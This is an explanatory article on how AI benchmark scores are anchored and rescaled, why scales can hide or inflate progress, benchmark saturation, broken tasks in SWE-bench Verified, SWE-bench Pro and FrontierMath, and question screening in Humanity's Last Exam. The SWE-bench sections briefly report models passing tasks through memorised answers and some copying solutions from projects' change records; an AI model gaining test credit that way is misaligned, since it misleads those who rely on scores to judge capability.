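# How AI benchmark scales are anchored to earlier models and reference groups, and whether this hides real progress

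## What is a benchmark scale, and what does it mean to anchor one?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI models and compare the scores. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and regulators and forecasters use them to judge how capable AI has become and how fast it is improving. Benchmark makers rescale many of the published scores against an older model, a group of people or a pool of rival models, so these scores are not plain counts of right answers. They also replace tests with harder ones once models master them. Whether these practices hide real progress depends partly on what kind of number a benchmark score is.

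*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where it meant a groove that surveyors cut into a surface as a reference point for measuring elevations. In AI, the paper uses the word for a combination of test data and performance metrics that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability and adopts as a shared way of comparing models. Anyone can inspect the data and metrics, but whether they represent the ability is a matter of judgement, and most problems with benchmark scales start with that judgement.

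### From answers to a raw score

The simplest metric is the raw score, the percentage of tasks a model gets right. People use it to judge both how well the model does on the problems in the test and how well it would do on the larger population of similar problems. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, keeps these two questions separate. The second needs a wider margin of error because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the test problems without differing significantly on similar problems in general.

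Every test also has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it can register whatever the model's ability. On open-ended questions these are 0 and 100. If each question offers four answers, blind guessing earns about 25, so in practice that is the floor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) bases its method for comparing tests on these limits. It treats accuracy as rising roughly in line with capability except where the test is too hard or too easy, and smooths the two bends into an S-shaped curve. A test reaches saturation when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

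The frontier is the best result any model has achieved by a given date. If three models score 40, 50 and 70 in successive years and a fourth then scores 65, the frontier stays at 70.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and its members did not agree. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that measurement comes in several forms, which differ in how we can change the numbers and still use them for the same purpose. Temperature illustrates the three forms that matter most here.

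A person without a thermometer can still sort days into cold, mild, warm and hot, and number those categories 1 to 4. This is an ordinal scale, which shows only the order of the categories. The labels 1, 2, 10 and 50 would give the same order, so the distance between two labels means nothing.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, on which equal differences in degrees represent equal differences in temperature. Three days at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). But it makes no sense to call the 20-degree day twice as warm as the 10-degree one, because each scale's zero is a convention and the ratio in Fahrenheit is 68 to 50. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give the general rule that the ratio of two intervals does not depend on the choice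 of unit or zero.

A ratio scale also has a true zero. Length, weight, duration and absolute temperature are all measured on ratio scales, so 300 kelvins is twice the temperature of 150 kelvins.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies these types to AI. Ranking models on a leaderboard, a public table ordered by score, is ordinal because it shows that one model is better than another "but not by how much". Training time and energy use are ratio scales. Perrier places a "hypothetical" capability score, inferred from test results with a statistical model, between the two as a possible interval scale.

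A raw score falls under more than one of these headings, depending on what it is used to measure. If it is used as a count of solved problems, both differences and ratios are meaningful, since 70 is 20 more than 50 and 1.4 times as many. If it is used as a measure of the ability behind the count, it is ordinal at best, unless someone can show that going from 50 to 70 took twice as much additional ability as going from 40 to 50. Perrier similarly distinguishes what an instrument indicates, such as a raw benchmark score, from the capability inferred from it.

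Not everyone treats Stevens's types as strict rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complained that designers of statistical software were building the types into their programs without addressing criticisms as old as the types themselves. Stevens himself thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal data, but he granted that doing so often led to fruitful results.

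Averaging ordinal scores as if the gaps between them were meaningful can lead to wrong conclusions, and may even change the ranking. Suppose judges mark answers as poor, fair or good, coded 1, 2 and 3. Model A gets two fairs and model B gets a poor and a good, so both average 2. Coding "good" as 4 instead makes B win by 2.5 to 2, while coding it as 2.5 makes B lose by 1.75 to 2. All three codings keep the marks in the right order. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data, which produces systematic inversions in the estimated effects that more data does not fix.

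### What an anchor is

Tong and Kolen (2010), in *Scaling*, describe scaling as constructing a score scale that attaches numbers to test-takers' performance, usually to help people interpret the results. An anchor is a fixed reference whose assigned value sets the scale's zero or unit. Three kinds of anchor are common in AI.

One kind of anchor is an earlier model. On its Capabilities Index (ECI), the research organisation Epoch AI chose to fix Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130.00 with no margin of error, while the models around it have margins several points wide.

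A human group can also serve as the anchor. Testers ask people to do the tasks and express each model's result relative to theirs. They usually do this by normalisation, which means subtracting one reference value from the raw score and dividing by the difference between that value and a second one. If guessing earns 25 and human experts average 75, a raw score of 65 becomes (65 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 0.8, or 80% of the way from guessing to the experts' average.

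The remaining kind of anchor is a fixed set of questions. Raw scores already use one, since getting none right sets the zero and getting all right sets the 100. School examiners also use shared questions to compare different tests. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60 on last year's paper and this year's pupils averaged 60 on a new one. The two groups may be equally good, or this year's pupils may be better and their paper harder. Examiners can tell which if both groups also answer some of the same questions. If this year's group does better on those, its paper was probably harder. The *equate Package Vignette*, the guide to a piece of software for comparing test forms, defines this anchor test as a common measure of ability available for both groups, and the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists the arrangement among its standard designs. It allows linking, which means estimating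 what a score on one version of a test would have been on another. With AI models, there is a further risk that shared questions have leaked into a model's training data and no longer measure the same thing.

### Why moving the zero or the unit hides nothing

Take three models, A, B and C, with raw scores of 40, 50 and 70. Someone decides to fix A at 100 and B at 150. Ten raw points now correspond to 50 points on the new scale, so each raw point is worth 5, and the formula is

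new score = 5 × raw score − 100.

Model C lands at 250. Another person, with a taste for small numbers, fixes A at 1.00 and B at 1.01.

| Model | Raw score | A = 100, B = 150 | A = 1.00, B = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 100 | 1.00 |
| B | 50 | 150 | 1.01 |
| C | 70 | 250 | 1.03 |
| Gap from A to B | 10 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Gap from B to C | 20 | 100 | 0.02 |

The second gap is twice the first in every column, and it would be for any choice of anchors. If the new score is *ax* + *b*, subtracting one score from another cancels *b*, and dividing one difference by another cancels *a*. A chart of these three models would therefore have the same shape on all three scales, and a reader who knows the anchors can invert the formula to recover the raw scores.

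People can still misread the result. C scores 67% higher than B on the middle scale, 40% higher on the raw scale, and 2% higher on the last scale. None of these percentages measures how much better C is, and the last makes a large gain look trivial. Similarly, a model at 150 on the ECI is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI warns that absolute values on its index are meaningless by themselves. Careless rounding does lose information. To one decimal place, all three models in the last column score 1.0.

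The guarantee covers only one test, with the same formula for every model. When several tests are averaged, each with its own anchors, the stretch chosen for each test also changes how much that test counts in the average.

### How a scale can hide progress, or inflate it

If shifting and stretching are harmless, progress has to disappear in some other way. There are four to look for.

A benchmark cannot measure gains beyond its maximum score. Two models that solve every problem both get 100, even if one could also solve far harder problems that the test does not contain. Because their scores are identical, rescaling them later cannot reveal the difference.

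Even when a model is below the maximum score, a scale can show a large improvement as a small gain. If a test has very few problems between two levels of difficulty, a model may improve from the lower level to the higher one and gain only two or three points. A reader who treats points as equal units will think that progress has slowed.

A new version of a benchmark can also hide gains. Suppose the best model scores 90 on a test, the test's makers publish a harder version, and a year later the best model scores 45 on that. Unless somebody runs the old model on the new version, or links the two versions some other way, the scores can't be compared, and even enormous progress over that year wouldn't show up in either version's results.

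The last possibility is a change in the tests that gets mixed up with a change in the models. Composite indexes such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combine several benchmarks into one number, are exposed to it. Imagine an index that averages three tests, on each of which the best model scores 80. The makers swap one test for a harder one, where that model would score 20. A new model then gets 85, 85 and 40. The published index has gone from 80 to 70, although the new model beats the old one on every test that both could take. (On the new set of tests the old model would have had 60.)

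All of these except the ceiling can also exaggerate progress. Replacing a hard test with an easy one raises an index even if the models haven't improved. If a test has many problems just beyond the reach of today's best model, a modest improvement will produce a large jump in score. There may be constant pressure to build such tests, since people want benchmarks that can tell similar models apart and so tend to write problems at the difficulty level where current models cluster.

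### The Y-axis problem

Squeezing deserves the most attention of the four, because it can happen on a single unchanged test even when no model is near the maximum score. Suppose problems come in four levels of difficulty. Model A can solve level 1, B can solve levels 1 and 2, C can solve levels 1 to 3, and no model can solve level 4. One team writes a test of 100 problems, with 40, 10, 20 and 30 at the four levels. The models score 40, 50 and 70, so the second gain looks twice as large as the first. Another, equally careful team writes 40, 30, 10 and 20. The same models score 40, 70 and 80, so the second gain looks only a third as large as the first. Both tests rank the models correctly, but neither reliably measures the gaps between them, and no choice of anchors will turn one set of scores into the other.

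In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues that plotting benchmark scores over time to look for speed-ups, interpret slopes or extend trends is uninformative unless the scores have natural units, which most lack. The typical benchmark is a "grab-bag" of tasks, and the choice of tasks and their weights stretches some regions of ability and compresses others. A 10-point gain early on may therefore represent a very different amount of progress from a 10-point gain later. Such scores can support loose rankings and show whether a model can yet do a particular thing, but they can't support claims that AI is speeding up or is halfway to some goal.

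Her example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose three original tiers contained 300 problems. A jump of 20 percentage points on those tiers means 60 more problems solved. That could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability or a single new skill that made 60 fairly similar problems solvable, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

She doubts that even the ranking is entirely reliable. In December 2025, it appeared to her that one Google model solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the harder Tier 4 problems, while another solved about 60% and 5%. The second model scores higher overall unless Tier 4 makes up more than four sevenths of the total score. Relying on a benchmark to rank models correctly therefore means assuming that they improve at tasks in roughly the same order, and sometimes they do not.

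Spacing the problems evenly in difficulty may not repair the scale, because a problem's difficulty depends on who is solving it. NIST analysed the answers of 22 language models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and found that the questions' difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty labels their writers had given them. Vaintrob considers whether pooling many benchmarks might average the distortions away, but she is sceptical because benchmark makers share habits and incentives. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend may therefore amount to something like three independent pieces of evidence.

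Her post is informal. She says that she has not vetted it carefully, has no real background in benchmarking, and does not know how badly existing benchmarks are warped. The logic holds without her authority because it follows from Stevens's account of ordinal scales, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes much the same case. She offers only two impressions of the size of the distortion, which is an empirical question. Different benchmarks do not seem to her to show their jumps and plateaus at the same time, and the jumps do not always match her sense of which systems were notable improvements.

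She does trust measures with more natural units, chiefly the time horizons of the evaluation group METR, which measure a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for it. (She discloses that a friend worked on them.) She also thinks even grab-bag scores can be used to compare time lags. If a cheap model reaches 50 this year and the best model reached 50 a year ago, the cheap one is a year behind on that test, however warped the scale, because both dates refer to the same point on it. This doesn't work near the ceiling, where all models end up with the same score.

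## How much progress does a benchmark hide once models near its top score?

A test becomes insensitive to gains well before any model reaches its top score. This is easiest to see with log-odds, which express a chance of success on a scale with no upper limit. A model's odds are its chance of solving a task divided by its chance of failing. A model that solves 88.1% of tasks has odds of 0.881 / 0.119, or about 7.4 to 1. Its log-odds are the natural logarithm of its odds, here 2. Log-odds are 0 for a model that solves half the tasks and negative for one that solves fewer.

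Suppose a developer releases five models in turn, all the tasks on a test are equally hard, and each model's log-odds of success are 2 higher than the previous model's. Each release then multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4.

| Model | Log-odds | Raw score | Error rate | Gain in raw score | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 88.1% | | |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 38.1 points | 1.8 |
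| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 38.1 points | 4.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 10.1 points | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 1.6 points | 7.3 |

The models are evenly spaced in log-odds, but on a chart of raw scores, progress would seem to have almost stopped after model 4.

Chance makes the last gains harder still to see, since a test contains only a sample of the possible tasks. By the usual 95% standard, a gap between two models is reliable only if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce. If the models solve shares *p* and *q* of the tasks, a test needs about

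*n* = 1.96² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

tasks to separate them. That comes to about 10 tasks for models 2 and 3, 46 for models 3 and 4, and 320 for models 4 and 5. If a sixth model reached log-odds of 8, testers would need about 2,400 tasks to confirm that it was better than model 5. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, has 500.

### Raw scores, error rates and log-odds

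The raw score is the right measure of how much work a model gets done. An office that gives model 5 a thousand separate requests will get about 16 more completed than with model 4, and if each request is worth the same, those 16 are the whole benefit. Raw scores are a misleading measure of ability, because points near either end of the scale take more ability to gain than points in the middle.

Some people prefer to count how often the error rate halves. By that count, the step from model 4 to model 5 is one of the largest in the table, at nearly three halvings. This measure suits work in which mistakes accumulate, such as a 20-step job that a mistake on any step would ruin. If the steps are independent, model 3 finishes the job 8% of the time, model 4 70% and model 5 95%. The "invisible" last gain therefore cuts the failure rate from 30% to 5%.

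Error rates understate progress when scores are low. A model that goes from 1% to 10% solves ten times as many tasks, but its error rate only drops from 99% to 90%. Near the top score, going from two mistakes to one halves the error rate but may be luck.

Log-odds treat the two ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 90% to 99%. But the even spacing in the table assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Real tests mix easy and hard tasks, so a model whose ability grows steadily will not gain equal amounts of log-odds on the whole test. Taking the log-odds of a raw score therefore does not solve the Y-axis problem, because it stretches the ends of the scale by a fixed rule regardless of the tasks. The rule also breaks down at a perfect score. On a test of 41 tasks, 40 right answers give log-odds of 3.7 and 41 give infinity.

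### How many benchmarks have saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks. The researchers took candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They dropped tests with unclear scoring or out-of-date leaderboards, and added some to cover neglected types of benchmark.

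They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are near its ceiling and too close to separate statistically. Top scores that are clustered well below the ceiling count as stagnation in their scheme, since a new kind of model may still score much higher. Reaching human level doesn't count as saturation, because models can pass the human average and still differ measurably from each other.

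To measure how tightly the leaders are bunched, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the gap's standard error. Calling the result *R*, their index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²),

which is 1 if all five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which they label high or very high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

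Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the upward trend with age was not statistically significant. This suggests that many benchmarks stop distinguishing between the top models within two years. It doesn't show how long a typical benchmark takes to saturate, because the data are a single snapshot of tests of different ages. The older group may also be missing tests that saturated so thoroughly that developers stopped reporting them.

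The figure of 29 is uncertain because the index measures only how closely scores are bunched. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get a high index even though they are far from a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that it is often hard to tell stagnation from saturation in practice.

The other reason is how they calculate the standard error. A few of their benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of tasks, and to stop these from dominating the results they use the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 tasks and the fifth best scores 91%. With all 400 tasks in the formula, the standard error is 1.8 points, *R* is 2.2 and *S* is below 0.01, in the lowest of their five categories. With the square root, 20, the standard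 error is 8 points, *R* is 0.5 and *S* is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category under both methods. Most changes were to a neighbouring category, and the two methods ranked the benchmarks similarly from least to most saturated (the rank correlation was 0.92), so the ranking is more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

They also found that benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, and they recommend larger tests. Part of that association follows from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap. The advice is still sound, as the calculation for 10, 46, 320 and 2,400 tasks shows. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether secrecy helps.

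### Ceilings below 100%

The best observed score is a reasonable stand-in for a benchmark's ceiling because the true ceiling is often unknown and often below 100%. Some tasks have a wrong answer in the key or a grading program that rejects good solutions, so a model that solves them correctly can be marked wrong, which distorts the benchmark's readings.

Suppose a model improves from 80 to 90 solved tasks out of 100, which halves its errors. If the test's makers add 100 trivially easy tasks, its score goes from 90% to 95% and its errors still halve. If they add 100 impossible tasks, its score goes from 40% to 45% and its error rate falls only from 60% to 55%. Near the top score, even a few impossible tasks can hide much of a model's progress. If 5% of the tasks in the five-model example were faulty and impossible to solve, model 4 would score 93.3% and model 5 would score 94.8%. A reader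 who assumed a ceiling of 100% would think that errors had fallen by about a fifth, but model 5 would make 86% fewer mistakes than model 4 on the solvable tasks.

SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can hide progress near its top score. Each task gives a model a description of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model then changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests, including those that accompanied the original programmers' fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by cleaning up an earlier version. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 of its tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

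The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company checked whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

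- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details of the original fix. One task from a project called pylint required a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three.
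- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass any of them, the ceiling would be about 84%, and the best models would have been within three points of it in February 2026. The slow rise in scores over those six months would then be weak evidence of how fast the models were improving.

However, models passed some of these tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, and concluded that the model had seen the answers. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required an option that the description did not explicitly request, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which Django version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce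 the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores while memorised answers raised them, and it is impossible to tell from the total which effect was larger. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgements, counting 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same 286 and counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate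 audit of the whole set, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

Some of the broken tasks can still be passed. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound even by the lower count of broken tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some faults make a task easier. The engineers marked 9.4% of the whole benchmark as having tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, while the agent-led review found only 4.1%. Copying may also have helped. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

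These faults make the final score hard to interpret, but they can't account for the whole rise. By the higher count, 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound. At the start, the best model passed about 170 tasks, so even if all of these were sound, it solved at most 35% of the sound tasks. At the end, the best model passed 587, so even if these included every broken task, it solved at least 338 sound ones, or 70%. The pass rate on sound tasks therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months. Copied answers could still have inflated this rate, since a model can also copy the solution to a sound task.

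The SWE-bench Verified audit couldn't have produced this kind of bound, because it covered only tasks that o3 tended to fail. It could find tests that were too strict, but was unlikely to find lax ones that inflated models' scores.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in fourteen months, and its makers corrected the problems partway through. Epoch AI added Tier 4 to its mathematics benchmark in July 2025 because models were catching up with the three existing tiers. The problem writers were mostly mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on research in their own field, then condensed it into a question whose answer a computer could check.

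FrontierMath Tier 4 had 50 problems, and Epoch AI kept 48 of them private for testing. The best score at launch was about 5%, and all the models' attempts together had solved only three problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

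| Model | Problem set | Raw score | Error rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | Original | about 5% | 95% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 87% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% | 69% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 62% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% | 17.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% | 9.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 2.4% | 3.7 |

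Epoch AI, which makes the benchmark, reported the results on the original problems in three posts, *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for GPT-5.4 Pro. 量子位 gives the three results on the corrected problems.

The test conditions changed more than once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the makers allowed models ten times as much text per problem, because models kept running out. It also describes a misstated sample problem from the lower tiers, on which several models got no credit for correctly answering the question as written. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems that had lowered several models' scores.

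In the full review that followed, Epoch AI first used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, then had mathematicians check them one by one, 量子位 reports. By May 2026 the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected set appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the makers repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, of which 41 are private.

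Nineteen of the original 50 problems had errors. If no model could have got credit for any of these, the highest possible score was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was about 61% of that. This is an extreme assumption, since models may still have been able to get credit for some of the flawed problems, but it gives a sense of how much the corrections could matter. The reported score rose by 45 points between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 38% to 83%, but the true rise may have been only about half that, from 61% to 83%. Running GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected problems would show how large it was.

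The corrections hardly affect the longer comparison. The same adjustment would raise the launch score from 5% to 8%, and the rise to 97.6% over fourteen months would still be an enormous improvement at this kind of mathematics. The corrections do matter for judging when models improved fastest, because the biggest jump in the table falls exactly where the problem set changed.

Another worry is that models had already seen the problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. But its models did better on the other 20, which Epoch AI held back. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 50% of the others, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% and 55%. These results make it hard to attribute the rise up to that point to memorised answers, though they are not evidence against leaks in later models.

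The last three results in the table correspond to roughly 34, 37 and 40 problems solved out of 41. Each model solved three more problems than the one before, so progress in raw scores was steady. But errors fell from seven to four to one, drops of 43% and then 75%, so by that measure progress seems to have sped up. Neither reading deserves much weight, because the 7.4-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra is smaller than the 10 points needed for statistical reliability on a test this short. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also rounds the top score to 98%, which lowers the apparent error rate from 2.4% to 2%.

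On 12 September 量子位 reported that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated because every problem had now been solved by some model in some run. GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem, though no single model had solved them all in one run. This criterion differs from the statistical test that Akhtar and colleagues use. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. His comment is some evidence that the ceiling reflects real mathematical skill, at least on that problem.

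From here on, Tier 4 can show almost nothing, since no model can beat Astra's score by more than one problem, or 2.4 points. (METR's time horizons run into a similar limit when models can complete nearly all of the longest tasks in its collection.)

Models score near the bottom of the scale on Epoch AI's newest test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Astra solved two, for a score of 3%, and the other four systems solved none. Those four may differ widely in ability, but they all have the same score. Makers of new tests often accept low scores at the start to leave room for improvement. Some deliberately lower the initial scores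 by discarding questions that existing models could answer, as was done for Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions.

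## What happens when questions are chosen because earlier models failed them?

Test makers can delay saturation by testing every proposed question on current models and keeping only the ones the models get wrong. This practice, called screening, leaves the models used for it with raw scores near zero, whatever their ability. A low first score on such a test mostly reflects how its makers picked the questions.

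### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. Current models can all answer 400 of them, and none can answer another 200. Models A and B are equally able, and each can answer its own random half of the remaining 400, so both score 60%. The two halves overlap on about 100 questions.

The test makers now use A to screen questions and keep the 400 it failed. These are the 200 that no model can answer and the 200 that A happened to miss. A scores 0% on the new test. B can answer about 100 of the questions A happened to miss, so it scores about 25%. Screening with A created this gap between two equally capable models. If B came out a year after A, a chart of scores on this test would show rapid progress even though B is no better than A.

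Adding three more models to the example shows other problems. Z is an old model that answers only 100 of the easy questions. C, A's successor, answers everything A can, plus 100 of the questions A missed. D is as good as C but unrelated to A, and answers a random 300 of the 400 questions on which models differ.

| Model | Score on the full pool | Score on the 400 questions A failed |
|---|---|---|
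| Z | 10% | 0% |
| A | 60% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 25% |
| C | 70% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 37.5% |

The screened scores don't show the 50-point advance from Z to A, because the makers threw away every question that recorded it. The real 10-point gain from A to C looks like 25 points, the same as the spurious gain from A to B, so nobody could tell the two apart from these scores. C also scores lower than D, its equal, because C inherits A's weaknesses and the makers chose questions that expose them.

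Screening distorts comparisons much less when the models are unrelated to the screening. B and D are 10 points apart on the full pool and 12.5 points apart on the screened test, so screening slightly widens a gap that already existed. The distortion is worst where a chart moves from the models used for screening to the first models that weren't.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known benchmark built from questions that earlier models failed is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in January 2025. Models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older exam covering many academic subjects, and the makers wanted something much harder. They collected questions from nearly 1,000 experts, offering a total of $500,000 in prizes, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted (Phan,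 Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

The submission system tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before any human reviewer saw it. Questions without an image also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question that required an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options.

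The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which roughly four in five failed the screen, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers. The screen must have eliminated fewer different questions than the 57,000 or so failed attempts, since contributors could rework a question and try again. Reviewers with graduate degrees chose the final set over two rounds. An early version had 2,700 questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that the makers settled on 2,500 that April, after removing errors and questions that a web search could easily answer. They keep a separate private set to check whether models have merely learned the public questions.

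| Model | Part of the screen? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The screening models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model always fails 100 questions and answers another 100 correctly half the time. The screen removes the 50 or so that it answers correctly. On a second attempt at the remaining 150, the model gets about 25 right, or 17%, although it failed all of them the first time.

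Guessing also complicates these scores, because about 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. Blind guessing on those would earn up to 4.8% on the whole test, and three of the four main screening models scored less than that. The screen favours questions with a tempting wrong option, so a model that reasons toward that option can do worse than one that picks at random.

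Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", and that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* similarly warns about ranking, and its leaderboard puts one model above another only if their margins of error do not overlap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, differ by about 12 questions out of 2,500. A longer test would shrink those margins but not the bias from screening.

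The same paper nevertheless treats the low scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts, and the publicity went further. Texas A&M University (2026), where one of the contributors works, described the exam as so challenging that current AI systems "consistently fail it". SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), a longer version of the university's text, explains that the makers eliminated questions that models answered correctly, then presents the low scores as showing how difficult the exam is. This is circular. The scores do show that experts could still write thousands of questions that defeated every model on the panel. They don't show what share of expert-level questions the models could answer, and the 70,000 attempts suggest that it was substantial, since on most attempts at least one model got the answer right. (Some of those attempts were no doubt easy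 first drafts.)

### Were the first gains on HLE real?

In the worked example, an unrelated model of equal ability gained 25 points from the screen. The advantage seems to have been much smaller on HLE. Grok 2, which is from the same generation as GPT-4o and was not used in the screen, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4o and less than the other three main screening models. This is probably because the panel had up to six models, so most surviving questions were too hard for every model of that generation, and there were few that a model outside the panel happened to be able to answer.

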